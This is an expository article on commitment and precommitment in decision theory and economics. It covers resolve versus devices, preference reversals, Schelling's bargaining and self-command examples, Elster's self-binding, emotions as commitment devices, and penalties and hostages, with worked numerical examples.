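# Internal Resolve and External Precommitment Devices

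## Why an agent may not do later what it decides now

A commitment is a decision or arrangement by which an agent tries to fix now what it will do later. The agent may not follow through, because it may reconsider when the time comes to act. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked what can keep an agent to its plan. The agent can decide firmly, or it can change its circumstances beforehand so that abandoning the plan is impossible or carries a penalty, or so that someone else can stop it from doing so.

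The usual illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses, sailing home to Ithaca, must pass the island of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax so that only he can hear the song, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs for release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry draws his problem as a tree. If the crew ties him up, he reaches Ithaca with some humiliation. If he sails unrestrained, he must choose again once he hears the song, either to sail on or to stay on the island for good. He would most like to hear the song unrestrained and sail on, and would least like to stay.

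If Ulysses only decides to sail past the Sirens' island, he can still change course when he gets there, and he expects that he will. Being tied to the mast prevents this. He also orders his men to add more rope if he asks to be released, because a captain who can command his men to tie him can also command them to untie him. According to the entry, some philosophers still fault Ulysses because he has to undergo a humiliation that a steadier man could have avoided on the same voyage.

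### Two origins

The modern study of commitment goes back to two economists who published at almost the same time on unrelated problems. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume between date 0 and date T. Standing at the present date τ, the person picks the consumption path C(t) with the highest value of

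∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

where u is the enjoyment that consumption yields at date t and λ is the weight the person gives to that date. The weight depends on how far off the date is, and not on where it falls in the calendar. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. He may care about that day because it is his birthday, which is as true in March as in August, or because it is close, which changes daily.

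As the present date τ advances, the discount weights λ move with it, and the plan that was best at the start is generally no longer best for what remains of the stock. The person then drops the plan, even though tastes and means have turned out exactly as expected. Strotz showed that this can be ruled out only if λ has the form kᵗ, a constant rate of discount. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957, so in 1957 the person keeps to the plan made in 1956.

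According to Strotz, someone who foresees that they will abandon a plan can use either "precommitment" or "consistent planning". Precommitment means closing off later options or arranging a penalty for misbehaviour. Strotz's examples included Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest and his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which meant forgoing interest he could have used. Consistent planning means giving up the ideal plan and choosing the best plan that one will actually follow.

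The other origin of the idea was bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled thinking of commitment in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, he has little reason to believe him when he says he will go no higher, because both know the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

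Ulysses binds himself to control his own later actions, whereas the buyer binds himself to influence the seller. The rope would hold even if nobody outside the ship knew about it, but Schelling points out that the buyer's bet needlessly reduces his flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it. The buyer's commitment must also be credible, meaning that others have good reason to expect him to keep it. Someone who makes a threat may even aim never to carry it out. For example, a union that commits itself to a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour has succeeded if there is no strike.

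Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, describes how Schelling, from the mid-1970s, applied the tactics of international conflict to people struggling with their own habits. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling proposes that managing one's own later conduct is much like managing another person. As a boy, he wanted to toughen himself like the polar explorer Admiral Byrd, so he went to bed with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision, but a cold boy woke in the night, too cold to fetch the blanket, and swore to put it back the next day. The scheme continued because the warm boy was in charge again at bedtime.

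### Resolve and device

In *Rational Self-Commitment*, the philosopher Verbeek (2007) imagines a modern Ulysses who leaves the office intending to go home to Penelope, but must pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. Verbeek is interested in the case where Ulysses foresees that he will prefer the bar when he reaches it, even though he will still be thinking clearly. If he would still want to go home at that point, he would not need to decide beforehand. If his friends' calls would make him lose his reason, it is hard to see how a decision alone could help.

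This Ulysses could avoid the bar by taking another street, which Verbeek calls causal commitment. Jon Elster, who defined self-binding as acting now to reduce one's later options, held that only this kind of commitment would work. Ulysses could also decide to go home and walk past the open door because he has decided to, which Verbeek calls rational commitment. He could still go in, and the beer is as good as ever, but going in would now be a mistake.

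Verbeek distinguishes resolve from devices. Resolve is a commitment that rests on the agent's will alone and leaves every option and payoff unchanged. A device is an advance change that removes an option, alters its payoff or gives someone else the power to enforce the plan. Devices therefore include more than the shrinking of the option set that Elster describes. The mast removes an option, the house buyer's bet alters a payoff, and a crew with orders to tighten the rope enforces the plan. In one of Verbeek's examples, deciding to attend a conference is resolve, and buying a non-refundable ticket to it is a device.

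Philosophers disagree about whether resolve makes any difference. Scott Shapiro argued that a genuine decision itself removes the alternative, which would make resolve a kind of precommitment device. Verbeek replies that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will, and nobody could be at fault for breaking a decision, since a broken one would not have been genuine. The opposite worry is that a decision cannot create a reason to act if it changes no option or payoff, and that claiming it can looks like bootstrapping. Verbeek accepts the bootstrapping but denies that it is vicious. The earlier Ulysses had grounds to distrust the judgement he would form in a hurry at the door, so it was sensible to settle the question in advance and leave it settled. The idea comes from Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which holds that agents with limited time and attention need plans that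 they do not readily reconsider. It is a good defence of resolve where agents have grounds to distrust their later judgement, but a different one is needed where that judgement is perfectly sound.

### Sophisticated choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes three ways an agent that knows all this about itself can choose its first step. A naive Ulysses assumes he can follow any path through the decision tree, sets off unrestrained towards the best one, and ends up on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses works backwards from the last choice. He predicts what he will prefer then, rules out the branches he will not take, and compares the remaining options, the island and the mast. Strotz's consistent planning is the same procedure.

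Resolute choice means carrying out the earlier plan even though the agent would now prefer something else if there were no plan. The entry gives two reasons to doubt it. Choosing against one's own preference seems to defy the notion of preference, and if an agent cares about honouring its commitments, that concern should be included in the description of the outcomes it is choosing among. The first objection depends largely on what "preference" means. If it means whatever the agent ends up choosing, resolute choice is a contradiction. Verbeek takes preferences to be comparative judgements of value, and on that view an agent can judge the bar better at this moment and still act on the plan.

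Sophistication is only foresight. An agent that predicts its own lapse and has no device to hand, and no resolve, will lapse on schedule.

### Four re-evaluations

In a re-evaluation, an agent reconsiders whether to do what it earlier decided. It may decide against the plan for four different reasons, and a commitment that withstands one of them may fail against another.

The agent's wants may have changed. Suppose an agent can have 6 units of some good on day 1 or 10 units on day 2, and it values anything it has to wait for at half of what it would be worth immediately.

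| Seen from | 6 units on day 1 | 10 units on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Day 1 | 6 | 5 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the 10, but on day 1 it takes the 6. This is a preference reversal, a change in which of two options the agent prefers as the time of choice approaches. Strotz's condition explains the reversal. If each day of delay multiplied value by the same factor k, the agent would compare 6k with 10k² on day 0 and 6 with 10k on day 1. Both comparisons would favor the same option, because the first is the second multiplied by k. At k = 0.8 the agent would wait on both days, and at k = 0.5 it would take the 6 on both. The agent in the table changes its mind because delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its value, while delaying it one more day doesn't reduce it further.

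People do choose this way. Gul and Pesendorfer cite experiments by Kirby and Herrnstein in which subjects preferred a smaller, earlier reward when it was immediate and the larger, later one when both lay in the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) entry describes a worker who always means to save for retirement but, as each payday approaches, prefers one more small indulgence first. A sophisticated agent on day 0 knows that it will take the 6, so it values its prospects at 3. It would immediately give up any amount less than 2 units for a device that secured the 10.

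An agent may also go back on a decision because it already has the benefit of having committed and only the cost remains. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Parfit (1984, *Reasons and persons*). A selfish driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to town only if the driver expects to be paid on arrival. The AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* entry quotes a version in which the driver is an expert at reading faces, so bluffing won't work. Suppose the rescue is worth 100 to the traveller and the payment costs him 10. A traveller known to refuse gets 0, and one known to pay gets 90. But once the traveller is in town, refusing leaves him with 100 and paying leaves him with 90, so refusing looks better.

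The traveller's preferences are the same before and after the rescue, with a free ride first, a paid ride second and death last. The only change is that death is no longer a possible outcome. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he foresaw what he would do, but foresight alone does not help the traveller. According to the AI Alignment Forum, an agent that chooses acts only by what they will cause knows that it will see nothing to gain from paying once it is in town, so it cannot honestly promise to pay. In the dialogue on LessWrong, a related discussion site, the traveller promises anyway, and the driver recognises the lie and leaves.

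This matters even if the driver sometimes misjudges travellers. Suppose he judges either sort of traveller correctly with probability p. The payer's expected payoff is then 90p and the refuser's is 100(1 − p), so the payer does better whenever p is above 10/19, or about 53 per cent.

Verbeek's defence of resolve doesn't cover this case either, because the traveller in town is neither hurried nor confused. An external device would work. Schelling observes that corporations count the "right" to be sued among their legal privileges because nobody could safely lend to them without it. The toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire rewards the mere intention to drink something nasty, has the same structure as the promise. A threat that has failed to deter has nearly the same structure, since its purpose is gone and carrying it out would only hurt both sides.

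An agent may also reconsider a decision because of new information or a new argument, and may then know better than it did before. Ainslie, who studies self-control, defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for the poorer option "in the absence of any new information about its value", so a change of mind prompted by such information is not impulsive. For Verbeek, new information may entitle an agent to reconsider a plan, but not always, since an agent under pressure at the last minute may still do better to trust the earlier decision. An argument can have the same effect without any new observation, if the agent notices a consideration it had overlooked. A precommitment device binds the agent even when there is good reason to reconsider, as the ropes would still hold Ulysses if the ship caught fire. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the reason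 people do not precommit more often, and he noted that they will also pay to keep their options open.

Finally, the agent's standards of judgment may have changed. Verbeek's example is Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys do not, and expects to change as they did. Verbeek says Mark should not bind himself now to a life without girls. Mark's preferences will reverse, as those of Ulysses do, but he has no reason to think that he will judge badly at sixteen, because what is good for a boy can change between eleven and sixteen.

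The distinction between Mark and Ulysses is harder to draw in life than in the stories, because an agent whose wants have changed for an evening can always describe the change as growth. Schelling admits that he often cannot tell which self to side with, as when people starving themselves out of vanity decide, for one night, to have a good meal in good company. Strotz went further, calling the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and concluding that respect for a person's own choices cannot settle which of them should decide.

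## Removing options and making irreversible changes

An agent that expects to change its mind can arrange things so that the change makes no difference. Elster built his account of self-binding on this idea. In Verbeek's summary, an agent commits itself when it acts now to remove at least one of its later options without adding any. Binding itself must also be easier than sticking to the plan later without help. For example, Ulysses can take a slightly longer route home to avoid a bar where his friends would call to him. Walking past the bar would take more willpower than he expects to have.

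In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster set further conditions. The agent must bind itself on purpose, so a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by mistake has not precommitted, even if she smokes less that day. The agent must also act, rather than just let something happen, and the act must set off a causal process in the outside world. Elster added this last condition to exclude "decisions to decide". He thought such decisions could work, but someone who has broken the same resolution many times has little reason to trust the next one.

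It can be hard to tell whether people want a restriction or something that comes with it. Workers who lock money into a pension may only want the tax advantage. Laibson (2015) therefore counts a restriction of options as commitment only if it is "pure", with no outside benefit such as tax deferral. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) gives an example that meets this definition. He knows that he will watch the late movie if his hotel room has a television, and he would pay extra for a room with the set disconnected. The extra money would buy him only the restriction.

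### Removal, delay and ignorance

Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) describes how people bind themselves by removing options, making them harder or more expensive to choose, delaying access to them, or keeping themselves from knowing that they exist. Schelling's *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (1984) gives a longer and more practical list, which the table sorts by what the agent finds when it later reconsiders.

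| What the earlier agent does | Schelling's examples | What the later agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the option | Keep no liquor or sleeping pills in the house; throw the car keys into the darkness; have someone leave you for eight hours at a motel without telephone or television | It wants to depart from the plan but has no means |
| Makes the choice early | Order lunch in advance | The choice is already over |
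| Automates the act | Have a device implanted that kills the patient after a severe enough stroke | There is nothing left to decide |
| Delays the option | Require notice before a relapse, and allow the notice to be withdrawn | It can depart, but not yet |
| Prevents the want | Shop for food right after breakfast; avoid the coffee or alcohol that makes a cigarette irresistible | It has less desire to depart |
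| Involves other people | Let a friend hold the car keys; submit to surveillance; exercise with a team | Someone may refuse or disapprove |
| Adds a reward or penalty | Pay $100 to a political candidate you despise for any cigarette smoked without a day's notice | It can depart at a price |
| Sets a rule | Use bright lines, small goals and no exceptions | Only its own earlier decision stands in the way |

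Some of these removals are temporary. A drunk man who cannot find his keys in the dark can find them in the morning, when he is sober. The motel works similarly, and Schelling compares it to the house arrest of the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. When the critic George Steiner visited Lukács in the winter of 1957–58 and marvelled at how much he had written, Lukács explained, "House arrest, Steiner, house arrest!"

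In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling imagines a man who will suffer intense pain for thirty minutes but can stop it by hitting a button any time after the first five. If he does, the pain starts again the next day, and this repeats daily until he has endured thirty minutes without a break. Someone who stops after five minutes every day has suffered for a total of thirty minutes after six days, but is no closer to release. Schelling thinks most people might never get through the extra twenty-five minutes. If he were the victim, he would want a friend to disconnect the button, and he would thank the friend afterwards. During the pain, he would still judge that it should stop at once and would pound on the disconnected button, but he could not end the session early.

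Removing an option can also make abstaining less unpleasant. Schelling reports that addicts past the acute stage of withdrawal feel relief when they know nothing is available. He also mentions doctors' reports that patients who are flatly told to stop smoking at once do so more comfortably than patients who have some choice. His explanation is that continually deciding whether to give in makes both the discomfort and the temptation worse, and removing the option makes that decision unnecessary.

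A delay leaves the option in place but makes the later agent wait for it. Schelling imagines a monitor that inflicts pain when it detects nicotine in his blood, and that he can switch off only on three hours' notice. If he craves a cigarette, he can start the clock, but he can reset it at any moment, so he needs to recover his resolve only once in those three hours to keep from smoking. Schelling says that some people manage this without a monitor, by promising themselves to wait. Knowing that a cigarette is never more than three hours away keeps them from panicking. They rarely give notice, and when they do, they almost always withdraw it. He admits that he can't quite explain why this works, since people might not agree to wait if they knew that the purpose of waiting was to change their minds.

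Ulysses uses ignorance to protect his crew. The sailors are free to jump overboard, but the wax in their ears keeps them from hearing the Sirens' song, which would tempt them to do so. The Roman philosopher Seneca tells a similar story about Julius Caesar, who found letters that neutral or hostile men had written to his rival Pompey. Caesar burned them to avoid the risk of becoming angry with the writers. Ignorance is also useful against coercion. As Schelling points out, a spy under interrogation cannot reveal names he doesn't know.

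It is hard to make oneself forget something one already knows. Schelling notes that deceit is common in managing other people but nearly impossible in managing oneself. It is hard to hide something and forget where it is, especially if one will need it again for a legitimate purpose. People who are always late sometimes set their watches ahead, but they know they have done so.

### Burning a bridge

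The smoker and the hotel guest want to change their own later conduct. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment and discusses the traditional view that precommitment is a calm decision made to prevent a heated one. This view fits the smoker, but it doesn't fit a general who burns the bridge behind his own army to change what the enemy does, because he may be calm both before and during the battle.

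In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains how removing your option to retreat can change the enemy's decision. If the enemy believes you would run across a bridge rather than fight, it may keep advancing until you have to choose. If you burn the bridge, you can only fight, whatever you would prefer, and the enemy has to decide whether to attack an army that cannot retreat.

Some invented numbers show the effect on each side.

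| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender retreats | +5 | −5 |
| Attack, and the defender fights | −3 | −8 |

While the bridge is standing, a defender under attack would retreat and lose 5 rather than fight and lose 8. The attacker foresees this and attacks. If the defender destroys the bridge, an attack leads to a battle in which the attacker loses 3, so the attacker does not attack. The defender then loses nothing instead of 5, because it destroyed an option it would have used.

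However, burning the bridge deters the attacker only if the attacker believes it has happened. If the defender burns it in secret, the attacker advances as before, expecting a retreat, and the defender loses 8 instead of 5. The attacker doesn't need to be certain. If it thinks the bridge is gone with probability s, its expected payoff from attacking is 5(1 − s) − 3s, which is negative when s is above 5/8. The defender therefore has to convince the attacker, while the attacker can still turn back, that the bridge is more than 62.5 per cent likely to be gone.

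Schelling relates this timing to a legal doctrine called the "last clear chance", under which whoever was last able to prevent an accident is responsible for it. In a confrontation that both sides want to avoid, each side often benefits from leaving that chance to the other. When the Greek commander Xenophon faced an attack he had not sought, he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine, so that only the enemy could withdraw. When he had to charge a hill, he left its occupants a way to escape.

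This kind of commitment can also bind allies. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where evacuating them under fire would have been very difficult. If the Communists attacked, his troops would have to fight, and Schelling thought the United States would probably have to help them. He adds that governments give up options to form an intention as well as to show one. A government that could still back out easily might not itself know what it would do.

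Burning bridges is dangerous if both sides do it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling describes a similar problem between buyers and sellers who can make an offer final by swearing to it. If they meet face to face, whoever swears first wins, but if they bargain by letter, each may have signed a final offer before the other's arrives. Then there is no sale, even though many prices would have suited them both. Similarly, two armies that each burn their bridges without knowing the other has done so may have to fight a battle that neither wants.

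Another traditional reason for burning bridges is that soldiers who cannot retreat may fight harder. In a standard economic model of a contest, this does raise an army's chance of winning. But if the opponent fights anyway, the better odds don't make up for the heavier losses in defeat, so the tactic helps the army only when it makes the opponent give up the contest.

### Changing the agent itself

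An agent can also bind itself by changing what it can do, what it wants or how it reasons. The result of reconsidering the plan depends on which of these it changed.

Wired jaws and mittens worn in bed change only what a person can do. A dieter with wired jaws is as hungry as before and may still have excellent arguments for eating. Because his judgement is intact, he may also look for a way around the wires.

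An agent that changes what it will want can reconsider as often as it likes and will still choose to keep to the plan. Schelling describes people who turn down a drink because alcohol would make them want a cigarette an hour later, and others who drink now to be braver in an hour. A smoker would gain even more from a reliable way to stop wanting cigarettes. In 1980 Schelling assumed that 30 million Americans would buy one. They were spending about $10 billion a year on cigarettes, and he estimated that the savings alone would make it worth around $100 billion to them.

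A change in what someone wants is harder to detect and correct than a change in what they can do. A dieter whose jaws are wired shut will notice if the diet was a mistake, because he still has his appetite. If he had lost his appetite instead, he would also have lost one thing that might have made him reconsider. The same would apply to software that edited its own goals.

An agent might also damage its own reasoning on purpose. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes an armed robber who enters a man's house, orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are on their way but fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold would not make the family safe, because the robber might kill them all to stop them from identifying his car. If the man refuses, the robber might kill one child to show that he is serious.

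The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he swallows some before the robber can stop him. He reels around the room, says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to go on. The robber now has no way to make the man open the safe, so his best course is to flee before the police arrive. He also has less reason to kill the man, who seems too confused to write down the robber's license plate number.

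The drug leaves the man able to open the safe and to reconsider whether to do so, but his thinking no longer leads from "he will hurt my children" to "I should do as he says". As with the bridge, the robber has to notice the change, and the man's reeling and raving make sure that he does. If the robber thought the man was acting, he might carry out the threat.

The drug also affects the rest of the man's reasoning. Until it wears off, he may hurt himself or his children, and he could not respond sensibly if the robber offered to leave peacefully. He accepts this risk because the effect is short and the alternative is probably death. Parfit (2001) holds that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it, a disputed claim that concerns resolve more than drugs.

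Someone who only seems irrational may get the same protection while giving up less. Schelling cites a character in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who carries explosives and keeps his hand on the detonator. The London police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, and Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated "automatically." Schelling grants that such displays can have some effect. But he thinks a government that has to appear responsible can't keep them up for long, and that actually becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make for convincing threats.

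### Anger and guilt

People may already have something like Parfit's drug in their emotions. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions work as commitment devices. As Collins (2012) summarises the argument in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt can keep a person from cheating even when cool calculation favours it, and anger can lead a victim to punish a cheat even when doing so would leave the victim worse off.

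Suppose recovering a stolen bicycle would cost its owner more than the bicycle is worth. A thief who knows the owner acts only on such calculations can take it safely. If he knows the owner has a temper, he may leave the bicycle alone, and the owner benefits from the temper without having to act on it. Guilt helps with promises in the same way. Someone known to feel guilty about cheating can get a loan or a business partner that someone who only calculates could not.

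The economist Jack Hirshleifer had made a similar argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). He distinguished anger and gratitude, which depend on what another person has done, from caring about people however they behave. Others can expect anger and gratitude to follow particular acts, so these emotions can make a threat or a promise credible.

These emotions mainly change what the agent wants at the moment of action. The angry owner reconsiders whether to pursue the thief and finds that he wants to, whatever the consequences. He did not choose to be angry at that moment, and the thief would have had less reason to fear him if he could have chosen whether to be. Anger can have the same effect as precommitment, but by Elster's definition it usually isn't precommitment, since the owner did not give himself a temper to protect his bicycle. Elster also observes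 that people may precommit themselves against anger, or to anger in order to get their way.

An emotion that deters others when they know about it can be disastrous when deterrence fails. Frank opens his book with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. As Prospect magazine retells it, the killers gained nothing from their revenge and brought further revenge on themselves. To explain such behavior, Frank distinguishes a person's immediate interest from the eventual reward of having a certain character. A reputation for taking revenge may protect a family for years, but the killing itself only harms them.

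The game theory behind Frank's account is disputed. Frank wanted to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that his theory depends on David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximization", roughly a disposition to cooperate with others who share it even when cheating would benefit them more, and that critics have refuted this idea. The article argues that emotions can still serve as commitment devices in assurance games, where each person prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

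The disagreement is partly about how to describe the situation. If guilt makes cheating less attractive than cooperating with a cooperator, the person no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, because guilt has changed what the outcomes are worth to him. If the guilt is too weak to do this, he still does better by cheating. However the situation is described, guilt binds someone only if it is strong enough when he has the chance to cheat, and it helps him win trust only if others can detect it. Frank thought they often can, because signs such as blushing are hard to fake.

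### How removal fails

Removing options often fails because the agent has overlooked a way out. Schelling describes a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in the kitchen disposal, swearing never to smoke again, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. Governments can fail in the same way. Schelling thought that most failures of American deterrence happened because an opponent believed the United States could still back out.

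Removing an option also does little good if the agent can easily restore it. The agent in the earlier example, which on day 1 values 6 units now at 6 and 10 units tomorrow at only 5, would give up as much as 1 unit to get the immediate reward back. The removal will therefore hold only if undoing it requires giving up more than 1 unit. Having to walk to a shop may deter someone with a mild craving but not someone with a strong one.

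Outlawing the option for everyone might not help either. Schelling guesses that most smokers would vote to put cigarettes permanently out of reach if they could. But the smokers who opposed the ban would keep a black market going, and those who voted for it would end up buying there too.

The means of some habits are easier to remove than others. A smoker can leave cigarettes at home, but someone who bites his nails always has them with him. Removing options is also easier when the goal is to avoid doing something than when the goal is to do it. Someone who wants to stop drinking can empty the house of liquor, but someone who wants to run three miles can stop at any point. To make himself continue, he would have to remove every alternative to running, which is why Schelling's examples for getting work done resemble imprisonment.

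An agent may also never get round to binding itself. Andreou argues in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that people who don't use a device to reach a goal may still care about it, and are not necessarily hypocrites about their priorities. Suitable devices can be hard to identify or obtain, and a procrastinator who sincerely wants to change may put off dealing with these difficulties too. This is second-order procrastination, which means putting off the steps that would prevent procrastination.

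The philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, helps explain how an agent can put off a commitment indefinitely. A man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every step seems worth taking, yet the highest settings are excruciating. Similarly, one more day without a precommitment device does almost no harm, but an agent that reasons this way every day will never have one.

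Present bias makes the delay worse. Suppose that setting up a device takes an immediate effort of 2, and that each day without it causes a loss of 0.5 later on. An agent that gives everything in the future half weight counts acting today as a loss of 2. It counts waiting until tomorrow as a loss of only 1.25, with 1 for the effort and 0.25 for the extra day. So it waits, and the next day it makes the same comparison again. After thirty days it has lost 15 to avoid an effort of 2.

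An agent that foresaw this would do better. If it knew it would otherwise wait d days, it would compare 2 with 1 + 0.25d and act at once if the wait were longer than four days. Foresight limits the delay in this example but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

### The cost of lost flexibility

Removing an option can be a mistake even when it works as intended, because a good reason to depart from the plan may arise after the option is gone. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers a drinker who gives up his car keys at a party where everyone else is drunk or unlicensed, and whose infant then falls ill. A friend holding the keys can at least consider returning them, which is impossible if the drinker has thrown them into the darkness.

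Whether binding is worthwhile depends on how likely such cases are. Suppose that giving in to temptation loses 4, that a justified departure gains 20, and that binding costs 0.5. Let q be the chance that a departure will be justified. An unbound agent departs in either case, for a good reason with probability q and out of weakness otherwise, so it can expect 20q − 4(1 − q). A bound agent never departs and always pays 0.5. Binding is therefore better when

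4(1 − q) > 20q + 0.5

which simplifies to 3.5 > 24q, so q must be below about 14.6 per cent.

| Chance of a justified departure | Expected result if unbound | Expected result if bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| 5% | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| 15% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 20% | +0.8 | −0.5 |

With these numbers, an agent should still leave itself free to depart even if departing would be wrong 85 per cent of the time, because a justified departure gains five times as much as a lapse loses.

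The calculation assumes that an unbound agent always gives in. If it gives in only half the time when it has no good reason to depart, binding prevents fewer lapses and is worthwhile only if q is below about 7 per cent. If it gives in less than one time in eight, binding isn't worthwhile even when q is zero. This fits Andreou's suggestion that devices may be needlessly roundabout for agents that can rationally resolve to do something and then do it.

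An agent may also overestimate q, because people under temptation are good at finding reasons why this occasion is an exception. Someone who estimates q from how often departing seemed justified at the time will count many of these excuses, and may leave himself free when he would do better to bind himself.

A delay can be a good compromise. Suppose it lasts long enough for the temptation to pass, and a justified departure is worth 15 after the wait instead of 20. The agent then loses only 5 when it has a good reason to depart, and the delay is better than remaining unbound when 4(1 − q) > 5q + 0.5, which means q is below about 39 per cent. This works for a smoker who may still think, after a few hours, that he has good reason to stop trying to quit, but it would not work for the parent at the party, whose child may need a doctor immediately.

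## Penalties, hostages and outside enforcers

An agent can also leave an option open but attach a penalty to it. A smoker who will forfeit a deposit if he smokes can still buy cigarettes. The device works only if, when he reconsiders, keeping the deposit matters more to him than smoking.

### How large a penalty must be

The agent in the earlier example can have 6 units on day 1 or 10 on day 2, and it gives anything delayed half weight. On day 1 it takes the 6, because the 10 is worth only 5 to it. An immediate fine of F for taking the 6 lowers that option's value to 6 − F. The agent waits if this is less than 5, so the fine must exceed 1. If the fine falls due a day later, the agent gives it half weight too, so the condition becomes 6 − F/2 < 5 and the fine must exceed 2.

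| Fine | Value of taking the 6, fine due at once | Value of taking the 6, fine due a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.75 |

On day 1, the agent values waiting at only 5, so it prefers to take the 6, and a fine of 1.5 deters it only if it has to pay at once. On day 0, both due dates are in the future and the agent gives them the same weight. It may therefore settle for a delayed fine of 1.5, then find on day 1 that it would rather take the 6 and pay tomorrow. The agent's bias toward the present, which makes a penalty necessary, also weakens any delayed penalty. Fines must be larger still if enforcement is uncertain. When the agent expects to get away with a lapse half the time, an immediate fine must exceed 2 and a delayed one must exceed 4.

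An agent deterred by a fine never has to pay it. A fine also leaves the agent a way out in an emergency, which removing the option does not. Under an immediate fine of 2, the agent will still take the early reward on a day when that reward is worth more than 7 to it. An urgent medical bill might make the reward worth that much, and the agent would then do well to pay the fine. But an unusually strong craving might also make it worth that much, and the fine is the same in both cases.

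The penalty can be shame instead of money. Schelling notes that people who give up alcohol or potato chips often announce it to their family or carpool, sometimes weeks ahead, so that shame will deter them. Elster described the same tactic in 1979 as a change in the options themselves. A smoker who has told his friends that he is quitting can still smoke, but not without sarcastic comments. Rothwell (2025) points out in *Ulysses Rebound* that Elster at the time ranked this tactic among the most important ways of binding oneself, because making an act physically impossible usually demands too great a sacrifice.

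Someone also has to collect the penalty. Schelling tried a scheme in which he could sleep through his morning exercise only if he went without lunch or a favourite programme later. It sometimes worked, which puzzled him, because he had to believe that he would have the fortitude to punish himself at noon when he lacked the fortitude to get up at seven. A bet with someone else avoids this problem but creates others. If the bet is with a real friend, Schelling thinks the true stake is the friend's respect. If it is with someone who isn't a friend and the sum is large, the bettor probably won't have to pay, because courts won't enforce the bet. Giving the money to a third party beforehand would help.

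Another solution is an enforcer who profits from the lapse. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, imagines a dieter who authorises his boss in writing to cut his wages by 5 per cent for each kilo he gains in a month. The boss will gladly use this authority, but he also has a reason to encourage the dieter to overeat, for example by bringing cakes to the office.

### Hostages

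A hostage is something the agent values and arranges to lose if they break the commitment. The stranded traveller from Parfit's example could give the driver his watch and get it back on paying the fare. Without the hostage, he would have 100 if he refused to pay once in town and 90 if he paid. If the watch is worth h to him, refusing leaves him with 100 − h, so he pays as long as h is greater than 10. The driver then has to judge how much the traveller wants his watch instead of judging his honesty from his face.

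Researchers study hostage posting with the trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust a second, who can then honour or exploit that trust. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* surveys this work and sketches a model in which a hostage makes exploitation unprofitable for the second player. The first player foresees this and can safely trust the second. The survey adds that hostages can also compensate the victim of a broken promise and signal what kind of person is making the promise.

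The desert case shows both effects. If the detour costs the driver 4 in fuel and time, a watch he could sell for 4 would cover his loss even if the traveller never paid. A traveller who means to pay also has less reason to object to handing over the watch than one who means to cheat, because he would lose it only for an hour rather than for good.

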